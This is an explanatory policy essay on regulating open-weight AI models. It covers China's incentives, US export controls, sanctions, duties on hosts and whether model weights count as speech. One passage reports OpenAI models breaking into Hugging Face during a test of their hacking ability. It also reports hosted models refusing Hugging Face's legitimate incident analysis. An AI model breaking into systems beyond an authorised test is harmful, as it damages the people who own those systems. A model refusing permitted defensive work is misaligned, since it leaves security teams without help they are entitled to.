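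*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains why Beijing might wait to restrict open-weight models. Open models win Chinese companies attention, customers and goodwill abroad. Officials already monitor the domestic internet closely, so they have little reason to fear that dissidents will use a downloaded model. American companies usually reach dangerous capabilities first, so Chinese officials may expect some warning before their own companies publish models with those capabilities. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted biological weapons could change their minds, though they might then require filtering instead of banning publication.

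The Chinese government could legally restrict exports of model weights by adding them to its list of controlled exports. It added content-recommendation technology to that list in August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok.

### What the law can still reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". There are several possible chokepoints, and how well each works depends largely on the model's size.

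| Measure | Model that fits on one gaming card | Model that needs twenty cards or a server |
|---|---|---|
| License before publication | Prevents release, if the developer obeys US law | Same |
| Entity List designation of the developer | May slow the next model, but not existing copies | Same |
| Duties on websites that host weights | Makes copies harder to find | Same |
| Duties on cloud companies | Little effect, since owners need no cloud | Cuts off most users |
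| Chip controls on users | Little effect | Raises the cost |

A government can prevent every later copy of a model only by stopping its publication. The United States can do this only for companies under its jurisdiction, and the best open models are Chinese. If it had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. Before forbidding publication, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also have to write a new exception to its rule excluding published files from export controls.

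An Entity List designation does not stop an American from downloading the listed company's weights, because the download sends nothing to the company. BIS listed Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025. Seventeen months later Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The listing did not stop Z.ai from producing a leading model, though the company might have done better with free access to American chips.

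Treasury sanctions could go further by barring Americans from doing business with a developer. But the main sanctions law protects imports of "information or informational materials", and no court has decided whether model weights qualify.

MacCarthy makes the best case for regulating hosts. Most people get open models from a site such as Hugging Face and run the large ones on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A US ban could reach all of these companies. Dangerous models would still circulate illegally, but MacCarthy argues that a ban would deter ordinary companies from using them, as laws against other illegal goods do. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding Americans.

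The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model supports Peng's argument about small files. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not recall those already downloaded. A 17-gigabyte file fits on a cheap memory stick, and its owner needs no cloud company to run it. MacCarthy's argument is more persuasive for models like Ergo, since almost everyone would have to rent the hardware to run them.

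Chip controls may also have unintentionally given Chinese companies another reason to publish their models' weights. Webster notes that Chinese startups have too few advanced chips to serve many customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own chips.

### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Any U.S. license requirement for publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

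The argument that the First Amendment protects model weights builds on the encryption lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, in which appeals judges treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers similarly publish weights so that others can examine a model and build on it. The argument against protection is that hardly anyone reads weights, that people run them to get work done, and that the numbers express no idea their author chose. Even if courts accepted the first argument, the government could still regulate what the weights do, but it would need good evidence of the danger.

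The most relevant precedent for licensing may be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic set no deadline for a decision and did not provide for a hearing before a judge. A similar letter forbidding a company to publish weights would be much easier to challenge, because the order to Anthropic restricted the use of a service rather than publication.

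Foreign developers have no First Amendment rights for what they publish abroad, but their American readers have rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver Communist propaganda from abroad. Hosts and users of Chinese models would probably rely on that case, but a court would first have to accept that model weights are speech.

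### What restrictions would give up

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. According to Uren, it went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

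Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that defenses developed this way can stop many later attacks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls that overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The objection is serious because defenders have to install each fix everywhere, while an attacker needs only one machine they missed. But the Hugging Face case also shows that hosted models with strict safeguards can fail defenders, a problem AI companies could partly fix by giving verified security teams fuller access.

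So far, surveys have not shown the expected harm. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. These polls would miss attacks on companies and governments, and they ended before Z.ai's newest model had been available for long.

Restrictions also reduce the influence of the country that imposes them. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. Lawfare reported that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen two days after the June order against Anthropic. A city that builds on an open model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warned in early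 2025 that controls on American open models would weaken US leadership while foreign users got around them through intermediaries or theft. It recommended assessing each model before release and limiting access to the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers.

That approach would suit American developers, who could run the tests before publishing, as OpenAI did, but it would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. MacCarthy proposes making safety testing a condition of selling in the United States and seeking an agreement with China on specific dangers such as biological weapons. China would have reason to accept, since a Chinese open model that helped someone make a pathogen would also be available to people in China.
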